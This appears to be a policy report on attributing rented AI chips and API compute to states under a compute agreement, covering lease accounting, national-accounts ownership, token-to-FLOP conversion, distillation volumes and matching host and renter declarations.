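Under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases, a contract contains a lease if the customer controls the use of an identified asset for a period in exchange for payment. To have control, the customer must be entitled to substantially all the economic benefits of using the asset and able to decide how and for what purpose to use it. An asset does not count as identified if the supplier can in practice swap it for another during the term and would gain by doing so.

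An hourly instance fails this test, because the provider picks the machine from a pool and can usually pick another. A dedicated cluster normally passes, because it consists of particular racks wired together in a particular building, and the provider could replace it only if it had an equally large cluster idle. Replacing broken servers does not count as swapping the asset. The customer chooses what to run, and nobody else benefits from the chips.

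The doubtful cases are contracts for an amount of capacity. If a provider with 40,000 identical chips promises a customer any 10,000 of them and may change which ones, the customer has no identified asset, but is otherwise in almost the same position as a customer with 10,000 particular chips. The accounting firm Deloitte warns that the treatment depends on the details of the contract, and that a company may have to record its cloud costs as a service, an operating lease or a finance lease.

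A customer whose contract passes the test does not become the owner of the chips, but it records a "right-of-use" asset and a debt for the payments it owes. If the provider classifies the contract as an operating lease, it also keeps the chips on its own balance sheet, so inspectors who added up balance sheets would count the same chips twice.

The provider removes the chips from its books only under a finance lease, which passes substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership to the customer. Common signs of a finance lease are a term that covers most of the chips' useful life and payments worth about as much as the chips. This stricter test is the more useful part of the standard for deciding whose stock the chips belong to.

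### Economic ownership in national accounts

The System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard behind figures such as GDP, distinguishes an asset's legal owner from its economic owner. According to the draft in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025), the legal owner is entitled by law to the asset's benefits, while the economic owner may claim the benefits of using the asset because it has accepted the risks. They are usually the same company. In an operating lease, the lessor remains both the legal and the economic owner. In a financial lease, the customer becomes the economic owner, as though it had bought the asset with a loan.

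The IMF's *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the System of National Accounts and its companion manual on international payments, treats a customer with a long-term contract for dedicated access to a server as the server's economic owner if the customer bears the operating risk. It also assigns investment in computing equipment to the owner's economy, wherever the equipment stands. If Tencent were the economic owner of chips in Osaka, the chips would belong to China's capital stock, and Japan would export the service of hosting them. The chapter is probably the closest official precedent for counting chips in one state as another state's stock.

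Operating risk is the practical difficulty because a typical cluster contract divides it between the customer and the provider. The customer bears the risk of having too little work for the chips. The provider usually has to repair them and keep them running, may have to absorb a rise in electricity prices, and keeps whatever value they have left when the contract ends. The 2023 note says that business accountants would probably treat long-term contracts for dedicated servers as financial leases, and that national accounts probably should too. However, it adds that the national-accounts criteria are narrower and that the company supplying the servers may bear the risks.

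Later guidance leaves the matter about as open. *Compilation Guidance for Cloud Computing*, a consultation draft from the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, treats the provider as the owner of the equipment if the provider bears the operating risk. Leasing computers without an operator is typically an operating lease. The draft also reports on a September 2025 survey of EU members by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. About half the countries replied, and they had trouble telling short contracts from long ones. Statistical offices therefore could not supply a ready-made list of quasi-owned clusters for use in an agreement.

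The SNA has one advantage over IFRS 16 for this purpose. It assigns each asset a single economic owner, so two states that agree about a contract cannot both count its chips.

### The American tax factors

Section 7701(e) of the US tax code lists factors for deciding whether a service contract is really a lease. In *International tax issues and cloud computing*, an article written before September 2014, Saake and Malone apply these factors to ordinary cloud services and conclude that they are services rather than leases, because the user does not possess, control or have an economic interest in the equipment. The US Treasury has since written separate rules for cloud transactions, so this report uses the factors as a checklist, not as a guide to current tax liability. The table applies them to a five-year reservation, which Saake and Malone do not discuss.

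| Factor pointing to a lease | Hourly instance | Five-year dedicated cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Customer has physical possession | No | No |
| Customer controls the property | No | Largely, since it chooses the jobs and often the software |
| Customer has a significant economic interest in the property | No | Arguable, since it pays for most of the chips' useful life but not their final value |
| Provider bears no economic risk | No | Partly, depending on repairs and power costs |
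| Provider serves no third party with the property | No | Yes |
| Price does not substantially exceed rental value | Unclear | Depends on how much of the price is for power and staff |

Not every factor has to be present, and Saake and Malone think a simple majority is enough, although some courts have decided otherwise. For a dedicated cluster, two factors fairly clearly favor a lease, one weighs against it, and three depend on the contract. Remote customers can never have physical possession, so an agreement that borrows this list would do better to drop that factor than to count it against every rental.

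Tax treaties use a simpler test. A foreign company can owe tax in a country where it has a fixed place of business, and a server can count as one if it is at the company's "own disposal", for instance because the company owns or leases the server and operates it. Choosing a particular server at a particular location is not enough. Applied to AI clusters, a customer that only picks Norway from a menu of locations would remain an ordinary renter, while one that runs a whole cluster with its own staff and software would look like an owner.

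### Applying the tests to reported contracts

None of the three contracts below is public in full, so the results are provisional. The figures per chip are simple divisions.

| | Tencent and Datasection | INF Tech and Indosat | Tencent and Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Up to 15,000 | 2,304 | About 100,000 |
| Host states | Japan and Australia | Indonesia | Several in South-east Asia |
| Reported sum | Over $1.2 billion in rent | About $100 million for the hardware | About $7 billion in rent, some 30% upfront |
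| Sum per chip | At least $80,000 | $43,000 | $70,000 |

Wccftech, a technology site, quotes the Financial Times as saying that Datasection's customer has access to "a significant portion" of the 15,000 chips. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* relays a Barron's report that the chips are for data centres in both Osaka and Sydney. If they include the 10,000 that Datasection planned for Sydney, a host-based count would credit Australia with two-thirds of the total.

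Benzinga (2025) reports that Datasection legally owns the chips in Osaka. Whether Tencent is their economic owner depends partly on whether its payments cover their cost. Tencent's rent of at least $80,000 a chip is nearly twice what Indosat paid for each of its chips. The comparison is rough, because the two clusters use different versions of Blackwell and rent also has to cover buildings, electricity, staff and interest. But even if those expenses took half the rent, the rest would nearly cover the cost of the hardware, which points to a finance lease.

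If Datasection's Tokyo intermediary holds the lease and sublets to Tencent, the chips could appear in some form in the accounts of all three companies. National accounts would count them in China's stock only if the risks passed through the intermediary to Tencent.

INF Tech's cluster passes the IFRS 16 test most easily, assuming the company has all 32 racks to itself. The racks are a distinct set of machines, and Indosat bought them for this customer. Buying to order does not settle who the economic owner is, since a landlord can also buy a building with a tenant already signed. INF Tech might fail before the contract ends, but any lender faces that risk, so it is no reason to treat Indosat as the economic owner. Who pays for repairs and who can sell the chips after the contract ends matter more, but neither is in the reports.

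Tan plays down INF Tech's access because 2,300 chips can fine-tune a leading model but are orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That seems too strong. A cluster of 2,304 chips would take about 50 days to provide the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for one model, even if the Blackwell chips were no faster than the older ones DeepSeek used. A cluster of this size can matter to a state's stock of compute, although it would be far too small to train the largest models.

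The Oracle lease has an American provider and the most reported terms. Tencent would pay about $14,000 per chip per year for five years, or about $70,000 in total, with roughly $21,000 of that due at the start. The hardware planned for Aolani's cluster in Malaysia would cost $2.5 billion, or about $69,000 per chip. If Oracle's chips cost that much, Oracle would need them to keep some value after five years to make a profit, which points to an operating lease. The reports place the chips in several data centres, and Tencent would have an identified asset at each site only if Oracle could not substitute other chips.

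The same tests would apply to American customers. Treating OpenAI as the owner of Oracle's chips in Abilene would not change the national totals, because the United States is both host and renter. OpenAI's planned capacity from Firmus in Malaysia would move into the American total if the contract amounted to a finance lease.

### Term thresholds and split contracts

An agreement could avoid these judgements by setting a fixed threshold, for example by counting a customer as the owner if it has exclusive use of at least 1,000 H100e for at least 12 months. The 12-month cutoff has precedents, as IFRS 16 lets companies keep leases of a year or less off their balance sheets, and in national accounts a software licence for more than a year is an asset of the user.

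Any such threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. INF Tech's cluster is about 5,760 H100e at Zakaria's rate. A customer that wanted it for five years could sign six consecutive ten-month contracts, or have six subsidiaries each rent 960 H100e.

Under the IMF's draft chapter, a one-year software licence that renews automatically counts as long-term. IFRS 16 counts a renewal period as part of a lease's term if the customer is reasonably certain to renew. An agreement on compute could likewise combine successive contracts for the same machines, and contracts held by companies with the same ultimate parent. The provider would find most such contracts in its own records. It would not detect a customer switching providers every ten months, but moving a large cluster's work that often would be expensive.

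A count of reserved hours needs no threshold. Reserving the 5,760 chips for 11 months comes to 46 million chip-hours and for 13 months to 55 million, so a customer gains no special advantage by signing the shorter contract. A stock rule with a 12-month threshold would count zero chips under the 11-month contract and all 5,760 under the 13-month one. The ownership test is therefore needed only if the agreement caps stocks and is meant to move reserved chips out of the host's total. A use budget or a burst limit requires only the number of chips each customer has reserved and the length of the reservation.

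### Subletting reserved chips

A company that has reserved too much can rent out the surplus. Tencent runs its own cloud business, so it could rent out 15,000 of its 37,500 H100e in Japan and Australia by the hour to Malaysian companies. It would then be a provider as well as a renter.

Under a flow count, the hours that the Malaysian companies buy should count toward Malaysia, and the hours that Tencent fails to sell should count toward China. Otherwise Tencent could remove idle chips from China's total by offering their hours for sale. Under a stock count, all 37,500 chips should still count toward China, because Tencent can take them back at short notice. If Tencent instead sublet the 15,000 chips to one Malaysian company for the rest of the term, that company would become their quasi-owner under the same rule that decided the original contract.

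A provider might also rent a customer's idle chips to others at night and return them in the morning. The customer's use would then no longer be exclusive, and the provider would have to subtract the hours rented to others from the reservation. If those hours were a large part of the total, the customer would no longer look like an owner.

### The power to cut the customer off

A company whose contract gives it every mark of ownership may still lose the chips overnight. Indonesia could order Indosat to disconnect INF Tech, or seize the racks. But it could do the same if INF Tech had bought the racks and installed them in Jakarta. The host's power comes from the location of the chips, so it would not by itself justify treating a renter differently from an owner.

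Renting adds parties that can end the access. The provider can suspend service, and so can a government with power over the provider or its suppliers. Tencent's five-year deal with Oracle depends on the US government as well as the host states, because the November 2026 rule requires a licence for services of this size that were already running. If the licence is refused, the rest of the term could be cut to a few months.

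A cut-off achieves more the sooner it comes. The 37,500 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 31 days at full speed, or in 104 days at 30% of peak, and the customer could then copy the finished model out over the network. The 90 days that BIS allows existing services would be almost enough for one run at 30% of peak, or enough for nearly three at full speed. A customer that had kept its reservation idle would have the most spare capacity to use before the deadline.

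## Model APIs and other indirect use

Companies that only buy access to a finished model have no contract for chips. They send requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. A renter-based count relies on invoices and allocation logs, and these list the company running the model rather than its customers.

One request can involve four states. Suppose a German insurer's chatbot uses Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and an American cloud company runs the model on chips in Malaysia. Such an arrangement is plausible. Huxiu's *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that Kimi and other Chinese models reach foreign customers through Amazon's cloud under revenue-sharing deals, and that these deals make it harder to say who the usage belongs to.

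### Three ways to assign a request

The host state in this example is Malaysia. A count by use could assign the insurer's requests to any of three other states:

- The chip renter's state is the United States. The chip renter here means the company that runs the model, even if it owns the chips.
- The model developer's state is China.
- The final user's state is Germany.

Used alone, each of these rules counts every operation once. Problems arise when states combine them, as another invented example shows. Companies from state A run models on 160,000 chips. Of these, 100,000 run A's models for users in A, 40,000 run A's models for users in B, and 20,000 run a model from B for users in C.

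| Assignment | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip renter | 160,000 | 0 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Model developer | 140,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 160,000 |
| Final user | 100,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 160,000 |

Adding the three rows gives 480,000 chips, three times as many as exist. If A counts by chip renter and the others by final user, together they declare 220,000. If A counts by final user and the others by chip renter, together they declare 100,000, and none of them declares the 60,000 chips that serve foreign users.

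Under an agreement meant to limit AI development, the compute is best counted toward the chip renter's state. The renter can stop answering questions and use the same chips to train a new model, which the insurer cannot do. The provider's records also already show the renter's compute, so no extra reporting is needed. Corvino in effect counted this way when he included the foreign users of DeepSeek's models in his figure for Chinese demand.

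The case for counting compute toward the developer's state is weak when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. Chinese models processed about half of its 172 trillion tokens between 5 and 11 October 2026, according to Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*. A developer-based count would credit that half to China, whoever ran the models. Sometimes the developer does run them. Huxiu reports that the Chinese company Zhipu said Chinese-made chips handled every test request for one of its models on OpenRouter.

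Assigning compute to the final user comes closest to showing who benefits from AI, but it would require locating millions of people and finding a way to divide a model's compute among them.

### From tokens to operations

API sellers measure use in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. The standard conversion, which *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) applies, is:

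FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training. For each token, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one, Trinity Large, that has 400 billion parameters but activates only 13 billion per token. Counting all 400 billion would overstate its compute about thirtyfold.

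The formula applies to both input and output tokens. Requests on OpenRouter in late 2025 averaged about 5,400 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so counting only output tokens would miss nine-tenths of the total.

A model with 100 billion active parameters that processes a trillion tokens a day does about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or 2.3 × 10^18 a second. That would take about 2,300 H100s at peak speed. At 10% of peak, a plausible level for chips that spend much of their time waiting for memory, it would take 23,000.

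The table repeats the calculation with token volumes published in 2026. Google's figure comes from TechRadar's *Future generations of AI systems will continue to accelerate* (2026), which reports nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through the company's own model APIs. China's comes from TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). All rows assume 100 billion active parameters because many of these models' sizes are not public.

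| Service | Tokens a day | FLOP a day | H100s at peak | H100s at 10% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1 trillion | 2 × 10^23 | 2,300 | 23,000 |
| OpenRouter, October 2026 | 25 trillion | 4.9 × 10^24 | 57,000 | 570,000 |
| Google's model APIs, third quarter of 2026 | 46 trillion | 9.2 × 10^24 | 107,000 | 1.1 million |
| All of China, June 2026 | 500 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 million | 11.6 million |

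The last figure cannot be right. Zakaria's central estimate of China's compute at the end of 2025, including rented chips, was 2.8 million H100e, and his highest was 4.8 million. At least one input must be far off, and the number of active parameters is an obvious candidate. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* calls 100 billion an overestimate for the open-weight models of early 2026. With 13 billion active parameters, the requirement falls to about 1.5 million chips.

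Caching is probably another large part of the error. When a conversation continues, the seller can reuse stored results for the earlier text, but the old tokens still count toward the total. Inc. Russia, citing OpenRouter data from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that cached prompts make up over 85% of the tokens AI agents use on the platform. If 85% of the trillion tokens in the illustration were cached and needed no new computation, the work would take about 350 H100s at peak instead of 2,300. The actual reduction in chips would be smaller because cached text still occupies their memory.

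The formula also leaves out much of the computation that long prompts require. A model compares each token with those before it, so the number of token pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length. By the method in *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), a prompt of 5,400 tokens has about 15 million pairs, while one of 100,000 tokens has 5 billion. The number of operations per token therefore depends on how long a customer's prompts are.

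Hidden reasoning tokens can make a customer's own records useless for checking the seller's meter. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and developers now hide that text or show only a summary. The meter has to include the hidden tokens because the chips produced them, but the customer can't count them.

Batching (processing many requests together) barely changes the number of operations but greatly reduces chip-hours. A seller with steady traffic can keep its chips busier than one whose requests arrive a few at a time. In the illustration, running chips at 40% of peak cuts the number needed for the same tokens from 23,000 to 5,800.

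Published totals also use different definitions. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that some providers count only the text their models generate, while others count everything they process. Huxiu finds that broad and narrow figures for the same company can differ almost fourfold. It warns against dividing ByteDance's reported 180 trillion tokens a day by China's 500 trillion and concluding that ByteDance has 36% of the market.

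A seller could avoid most of these problems by starting with the chip-hours on its invoices and dividing them among users' states in proportion to tokens. If a model ran on 23,000 chips and French customers sent 20% of its tokens, the seller would assign 4,600 chips to France. An error in the number of active parameters would then not affect any state's share. Cached tokens would need a lower weight than new ones, and the ratio of their prices might be a rough guide to that weight. No published proposal seems to describe this method.

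### Fine-tuning, synthetic data and distillation

Most API use produces only an answer, but some customers use a model to build or improve another one, which matters more to an agreement on AI development.

Fine-tuning services are the easiest case. The customer supplies examples and the seller trains a copy of its model on them. *UberWeb* uses the standard estimate for training compute, 6 × active parameters × tokens, which is three times the compute needed to process the same text when answering a question. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion active parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 170 chip-hours at peak. The customer decides what the model learns, so the compute should probably count toward the customer's state. The seller can meter it because the job runs separately from ordinary requests.

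Synthetic data is text generated by one model and used to train another. Distillation is training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Developers often distill their own models but object when competitors distill them without permission.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, provides some evidence about 2025. It names six Chinese companies that took billions of tokens from American models, starting in late 2024 at the latest. Its details need care, because it lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out early that year and OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August.

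The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives later and larger numbers:

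| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The companies used Claude for more than answers to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu also used it to grade its own models' outputs and write training tasks, and Alibaba used it to help build the software in which it trains its models.

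OpenAI has reported similar evidence on a smaller scale. In February it told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning. These attempts peaked at 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI placed people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but was not sure that all the operators were a single actor. It also noted that the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

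Outsiders cannot check these attributions, which rely largely on the developers' own account data, and both companies gain commercially if governments restrict their Chinese competitors. Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government also rejects the accusations. Still, a developer can fairly reliably count requests from accounts it has linked, so the request volumes are probably more reliable than the claims about how much the student models gained.

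Even if the figures are accurate, this use would add very little to a count of compute. The table's exchanges total about 190 million. At 6,000 tokens each, OpenRouter's average, and with 100 billion active parameters, they come to 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about 630,000 H100-hours at 10% of peak, or 72 H100s running for a year. The true number could be much higher, because Claude may be larger than assumed (Anthropic does not publish its size) and long coding sessions use far more tokens. If each exchange averaged 100,000 tokens, with no caching, the total would equal about 1,200 H100s running for a year. Zakaria's central estimate of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad is more than 800 times that.

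The compute a distiller uses to train its student model still counts toward the distiller's state. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, explains that a student's ability depends partly on the number of outputs obtained and partly on the compute available to train it, so a distiller still needs chips. But a renter-based count does not reflect that each operation of that training may achieve more than it would without the teacher, much as if the company had found a better algorithm.

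It seems better to keep distillation out of the compute total and deal with it separately. If an agreement credited the student's state with part of the teacher's training compute, it would count operations that the developer's state has already counted, and nobody can say what share of them to attribute to a given set of answers. American lawmakers are already treating distillation separately. According to a report by the think tank CNAS (2026), the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April 2026. It would direct the government to identify and punish those who extract a model's abilities without permission.

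Distillation from an open-weight model raises no such problem if the developer of the student model runs the teacher model itself. The South China Morning Post claims that the American company Thinking Machines used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its own model. If Thinking Machines ran Kimi on rented chips, a renter-based count would credit that compute to the United States along with the company's other training compute.

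### What API sellers know about their users

An API seller can see the text of requests, which a company renting out whole machines normally can't. It also has account details, payment records and network addresses. In its February report, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched the timing of MiniMax's requests to its published product plans. But this took an investigation of suspicious accounts, and no seller could do the same for every customer.

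Developers already restrict sales by region and ownership. OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Anthropic does not sell Claude there either, but Chinese companies were using it through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. The ban covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

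Anthropic's rule resembles the ownership tests for assigning a renter to a state. The 45% Chinese stake in Tarn AI, the invented London company, is below the 50% threshold. Anthropic's broader wording about control could still cover the company if Anthropic learned of the agreement that lets the Chinese shareholder appoint most of the directors.

The September report shows how customers get around such rules. Proxy services, known as "transfer stations", open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards, then resell access. Most of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used in one ten-day period appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, so a count based on apparent location would have counted their use toward those two countries. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or use from an excluded country, it can demand proof of identity, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it.

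Intermediaries also hide users without fraud. The three American agencies warn that some aggregators automatically obscure user information before passing a request on. An ordinary business customer may have built Claude into a product with a million users, and Anthropic would see only the business.

Anthropic reports that over the ten days, Moonshot used the accounts to forward almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and passed off the answers as Kimi's. If both companies declared the tokens they served, the tokens for these requests would be counted twice. Counting from chip records would assign them once, to Anthropic.

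In June 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone instead of separating its users by nationality, which suggests how hard it is to sort users quickly. A count of compute would need a company's home state, which is easier to establish than each person's nationality. But Greenberg Traurig points out that the order also covered people who used the models indirectly, through software that sends requests automatically, and a count by final user would also have difficulty identifying such people.

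### A minimum threshold

An agreement could attribute ordinary API use to the company running the model, which for a closed model is usually its developer, and reassign only the use of very large customers. Tan suggests something similar for cloud rental, with compliance audits once a renter exceeds a certain amount of compute. Jones Day notes that the US remote access rule already covers compute used to train or supply models for companies from listed states, even if those companies don't rent the chips themselves.

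On the illustration's assumptions, at 10% of peak, a threshold of a million chip-hours a year would equal 1.8 trillion tokens a year, or about 800,000 average requests a day. Few customers would reach it, so sellers could check those few thoroughly and would not need to know where the rest live. The seller's state would have to subtract any hours it reassigned to other states, as with resellers of chips, or those hours would count twice.

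The main drawback is for states whose companies serve foreign customers. If half of the requests to Google's APIs came from abroad (an invented share), about 530,000 chips' worth of the United States' use budget would go to foreign customers on the table's assumptions. If the country were near its limit, it might press Google to cut them off so that American developers had more compute for training. The customers' states would benefit from the models without using any of their own budgets. Counting all of this compute toward the final users' states would remove this pressure, but a developer's state could then shrink its total by overstating its foreign sales, and other states would have little means of checking.

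A threshold does little against distillation. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were of average length for OpenRouter, they would have used about 500,000 chip-hours, and at that pace Alibaba would have crossed the threshold after six months. But that is only about 140 chip-hours for each of the 3,500 accounts it used at its peak. The seller would notice only by linking the accounts, and would then be more likely to ban them than to report their compute. A threshold low enough to catch an account of that size would also cover thousands of ordinary businesses.

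Fine-tuning could be an exception to the threshold. Sellers can meter fine-tuning jobs separately, so they could assign them to the customer's state at any size, or above a much lower threshold than the one for answers. Otherwise a company could have its models trained through another state's API sellers, and the compute would never appear in its own state's total.

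## Comparing host and renter declarations

The provider and the customer each have a record of every cross-border chip rental. If the host state collects the providers' records and the renting state collects the customers' records, their totals should agree. A difference means that at least one total is wrong or that the states are measuring different things. Economists check trade figures the same way, since one country's exports to another are the other country's imports. They call the paired records mirror statistics.

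### Mirror statistics in trade

A common measure of the mismatch, or asymmetry, is:

Asymmetry = (exporter's figure − importer's figure) ÷ average of the two figures

Dividing the difference between the exporter's and importer's figures by their average avoids having to decide which country is right. The result is zero when the figures match and 200% when the importer records nothing.

The gaps can be very large even between friendly countries with good statistics. In August 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) compared British figures for trade in services with those of 50 partner countries. Britain recorded £62.2 billion more in services exports to the United States in 2024 than the United States recorded as imports from Britain, an asymmetry of 59.9%. This implies that Britain counted about £135 billion and the United States about £73 billion.

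About £41 billion of the £62.2 billion gap is in "other business services", where the ONS includes fees that companies in the same group charge each other and the Americans do not. The ONS attributes £14.6 billion of the gap to differences in classification like this one. It also labels the whole gap "definitional", partly because American figures treat Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man as part of the UK. That label explains little, because a wider definition of the UK should make the American figure larger, and it is the smaller of the two. When the ONS compares only the types of service that both countries report, the gap is still £62.3 billion.

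Britain and the United States have published conflicting figures on their trade with each other for years. In 2016 each reported a surplus in services with the other, £22.5 billion in the British figures and £10.4 billion in the American ones (ONS, 2018). The Fiscal Times' *UK surplus?* reports that the two statistical agencies had explained only £4 billion of the mismatch. Neither government had an obvious reason to deceive the other, so a large gap between host and renter declarations is by itself weak evidence of cheating.

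A gap can also open when one state changes how it counts. In January 2022 Britain began recording imports from the EU by the country that made the goods instead of the country that sent them. A Chinese machine that arrives from a Dutch warehouse now counts as an import from China, although the Dutch would still record an export to Britain. HM Revenue & Customs, the British tax authority, reports in *Asymmetries in international trade in goods statistics* (2025) that the total mismatch in British goods imports rose from $71.4 billion in 2021 to $165.9 billion in 2023. It thinks the change may have affected the gaps but does not say by how much. Declarations of rented compute would have the same problem if the host recorded the first customer on a contract and the renting state recorded the last.

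### Why cloud services are harder to match

Some of the largest gaps involve computer services, the category that includes cloud computing. Ireland reported more than three times as much in services exports to Britain in 2024 as Britain reported in services imports from Ireland. Telecommunications, computer and information services made up £18.5 billion of the £30.5 billion difference. The ONS does not show how much of this was cloud computing, but the way multinational companies send their bills is a plausible cause of the gap. According to the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, Ireland and the Netherlands supplied 53% of the computer services that OECD countries exported in 2016, although they accounted for only 2% of OECD GDP.

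The working group's draft guidance on cloud statistics, which IMF staff prepared with several statistical agencies, illustrates the billing problem. Customers in country A pay 100 to a cloud company's headquarters in country C, but the data centre that serves them is in country B. Headquarters pays the data centre 60 to cover its costs. Ideally, A would record an import of 100 from B. In practice, the working group recommends following the payments, so A records an import of 100 from C, and C records an import of 60 from B. Some companies bill through Luxembourg, which would then record the 100 as both an import and an export.

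The working group prefers this method because even providers may not know where they process a customer's data at a given moment. Statisticians in different countries would also guess the location differently, creating new mismatches. But the method gives the wrong answer for a count of compute. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia through an American provider, the payments show China buying from the United States and the United States buying from Malaysia, but not that the Chinese company uses chips in Malaysia.

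Two other cases in the draft would cause trouble. When a foreign cloud company serves local customers through a local subsidiary and data centre, no payment for the service crosses a border. If a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary rented chips in Singapore this way, the rental would not appear in trade statistics, though a count by ultimate parent would credit those chips to China. In the second case, software companies rent their infrastructure from another company, as they often do, usually without their customers knowing the details. The working group tells statisticians to trace the service no further than the company that signed the customer's contract.

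Asking companies directly has had limited success. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis added questions on cloud sales to its surveys of multinational companies, but few companies answered them, and some that reported sales were not cloud providers.

An agreement on compute could avoid part of this by counting chip-hours, which don't depend on the prices that companies charge their own subsidiaries. A large training cluster stays in one place for months, and the provider usually knows the region even for a small rental. But finding the customer behind the contract would be as hard as it is in trade statistics.

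### A procedure for compute

No published proposal seems to describe how states would compare declarations of rented compute, but two arrangements do something similar for physical goods. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare how much of certain chemicals they traded with each other, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the declarations. States under nuclear safeguards report shipments and receipts of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The procedure below adapts both arrangements.

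Both states would first need a common unit. They could declare reserved chip-hours for each model of chip, and the agreement's secretariat would convert them into H100e using a shared table. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) shows how easily states make mistakes with units. Some declare kilograms as tonnes or litres as weight, and others write "1,500", which means fifteen hundred in some countries and one and a half in others.

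Both declarations could cover a calendar quarter and count each hour of compute when the provider delivered it. Chemicals that leave one country in December and arrive in another in January cause a discrepancy in both years. A lease could also cause discrepancies if the provider recorded an advance payment immediately while the customer spread it over five years.

The provider would give each contract a number, which the customer and any reseller would repeat in their own reports. The IAEA's experience suggests that matching reports is difficult without good data from both parties. According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (2016), by researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the agency received reports of about 500,000 transfers of nuclear material a year. Its software could match about 95% of the domestic transfers but only 25% of the foreign ones. Receivers are supposed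 to report the shipper's name for each batch alongside their own name for it, but *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names to Increase the Efficiency and Timeliness* reports that this has had mixed success. Large compute contracts are probably few enough for people to match whatever the software misses.

The secretariat would match individual contracts before it compared national totals. Otherwise, a state could leave out one contract for 10,000 chips, overstate another by the same amount and still declare the right total.

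The agreement would need a tolerance below which differences between host and renter declarations are ignored. The OPCW uses fixed quantities, such as 30 tonnes for chemicals that industry uses on a large scale. A fixed quantity also suits compute better than a percentage, because 2% of 300,000 chips is 6,000, more than the Norwegian cluster that ByteDance's subsidiary rents. A tolerance of 1,000 H100e would be about 2.2 million chip-hours a quarter. A state that rented from 40 hosts could understate each rental by almost that much, so the agreement would also need to limit the total of a state's differences.

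The tolerance would have to apply to national totals. In one of the OPCW's examples, two states ask each company to report only if its own trade exceeds the treaty's threshold. One state then declares exports of 1.2 tonnes and the other declares imports of 2.6 tonnes, although every company has followed its national law. Small cloud customers could cause the same kind of mismatch.

When a difference exceeded the tolerance, the secretariat would query both states. The OPCW sends many such queries, each with a reply form that lists common causes. For some of these causes, the corrected figure automatically amends the state's declaration. Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) reports discrepancies in 581 of the 817 above-threshold transfers declared for 2019 (71%), involving 92 states. OPCW members had agreed in 2008 on what "import" meant for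 these declarations, a decision that the World Trade Organization (WTO) describes as an attempt to reduce the mismatches. So a shared definition helps only if companies and officials apply it.

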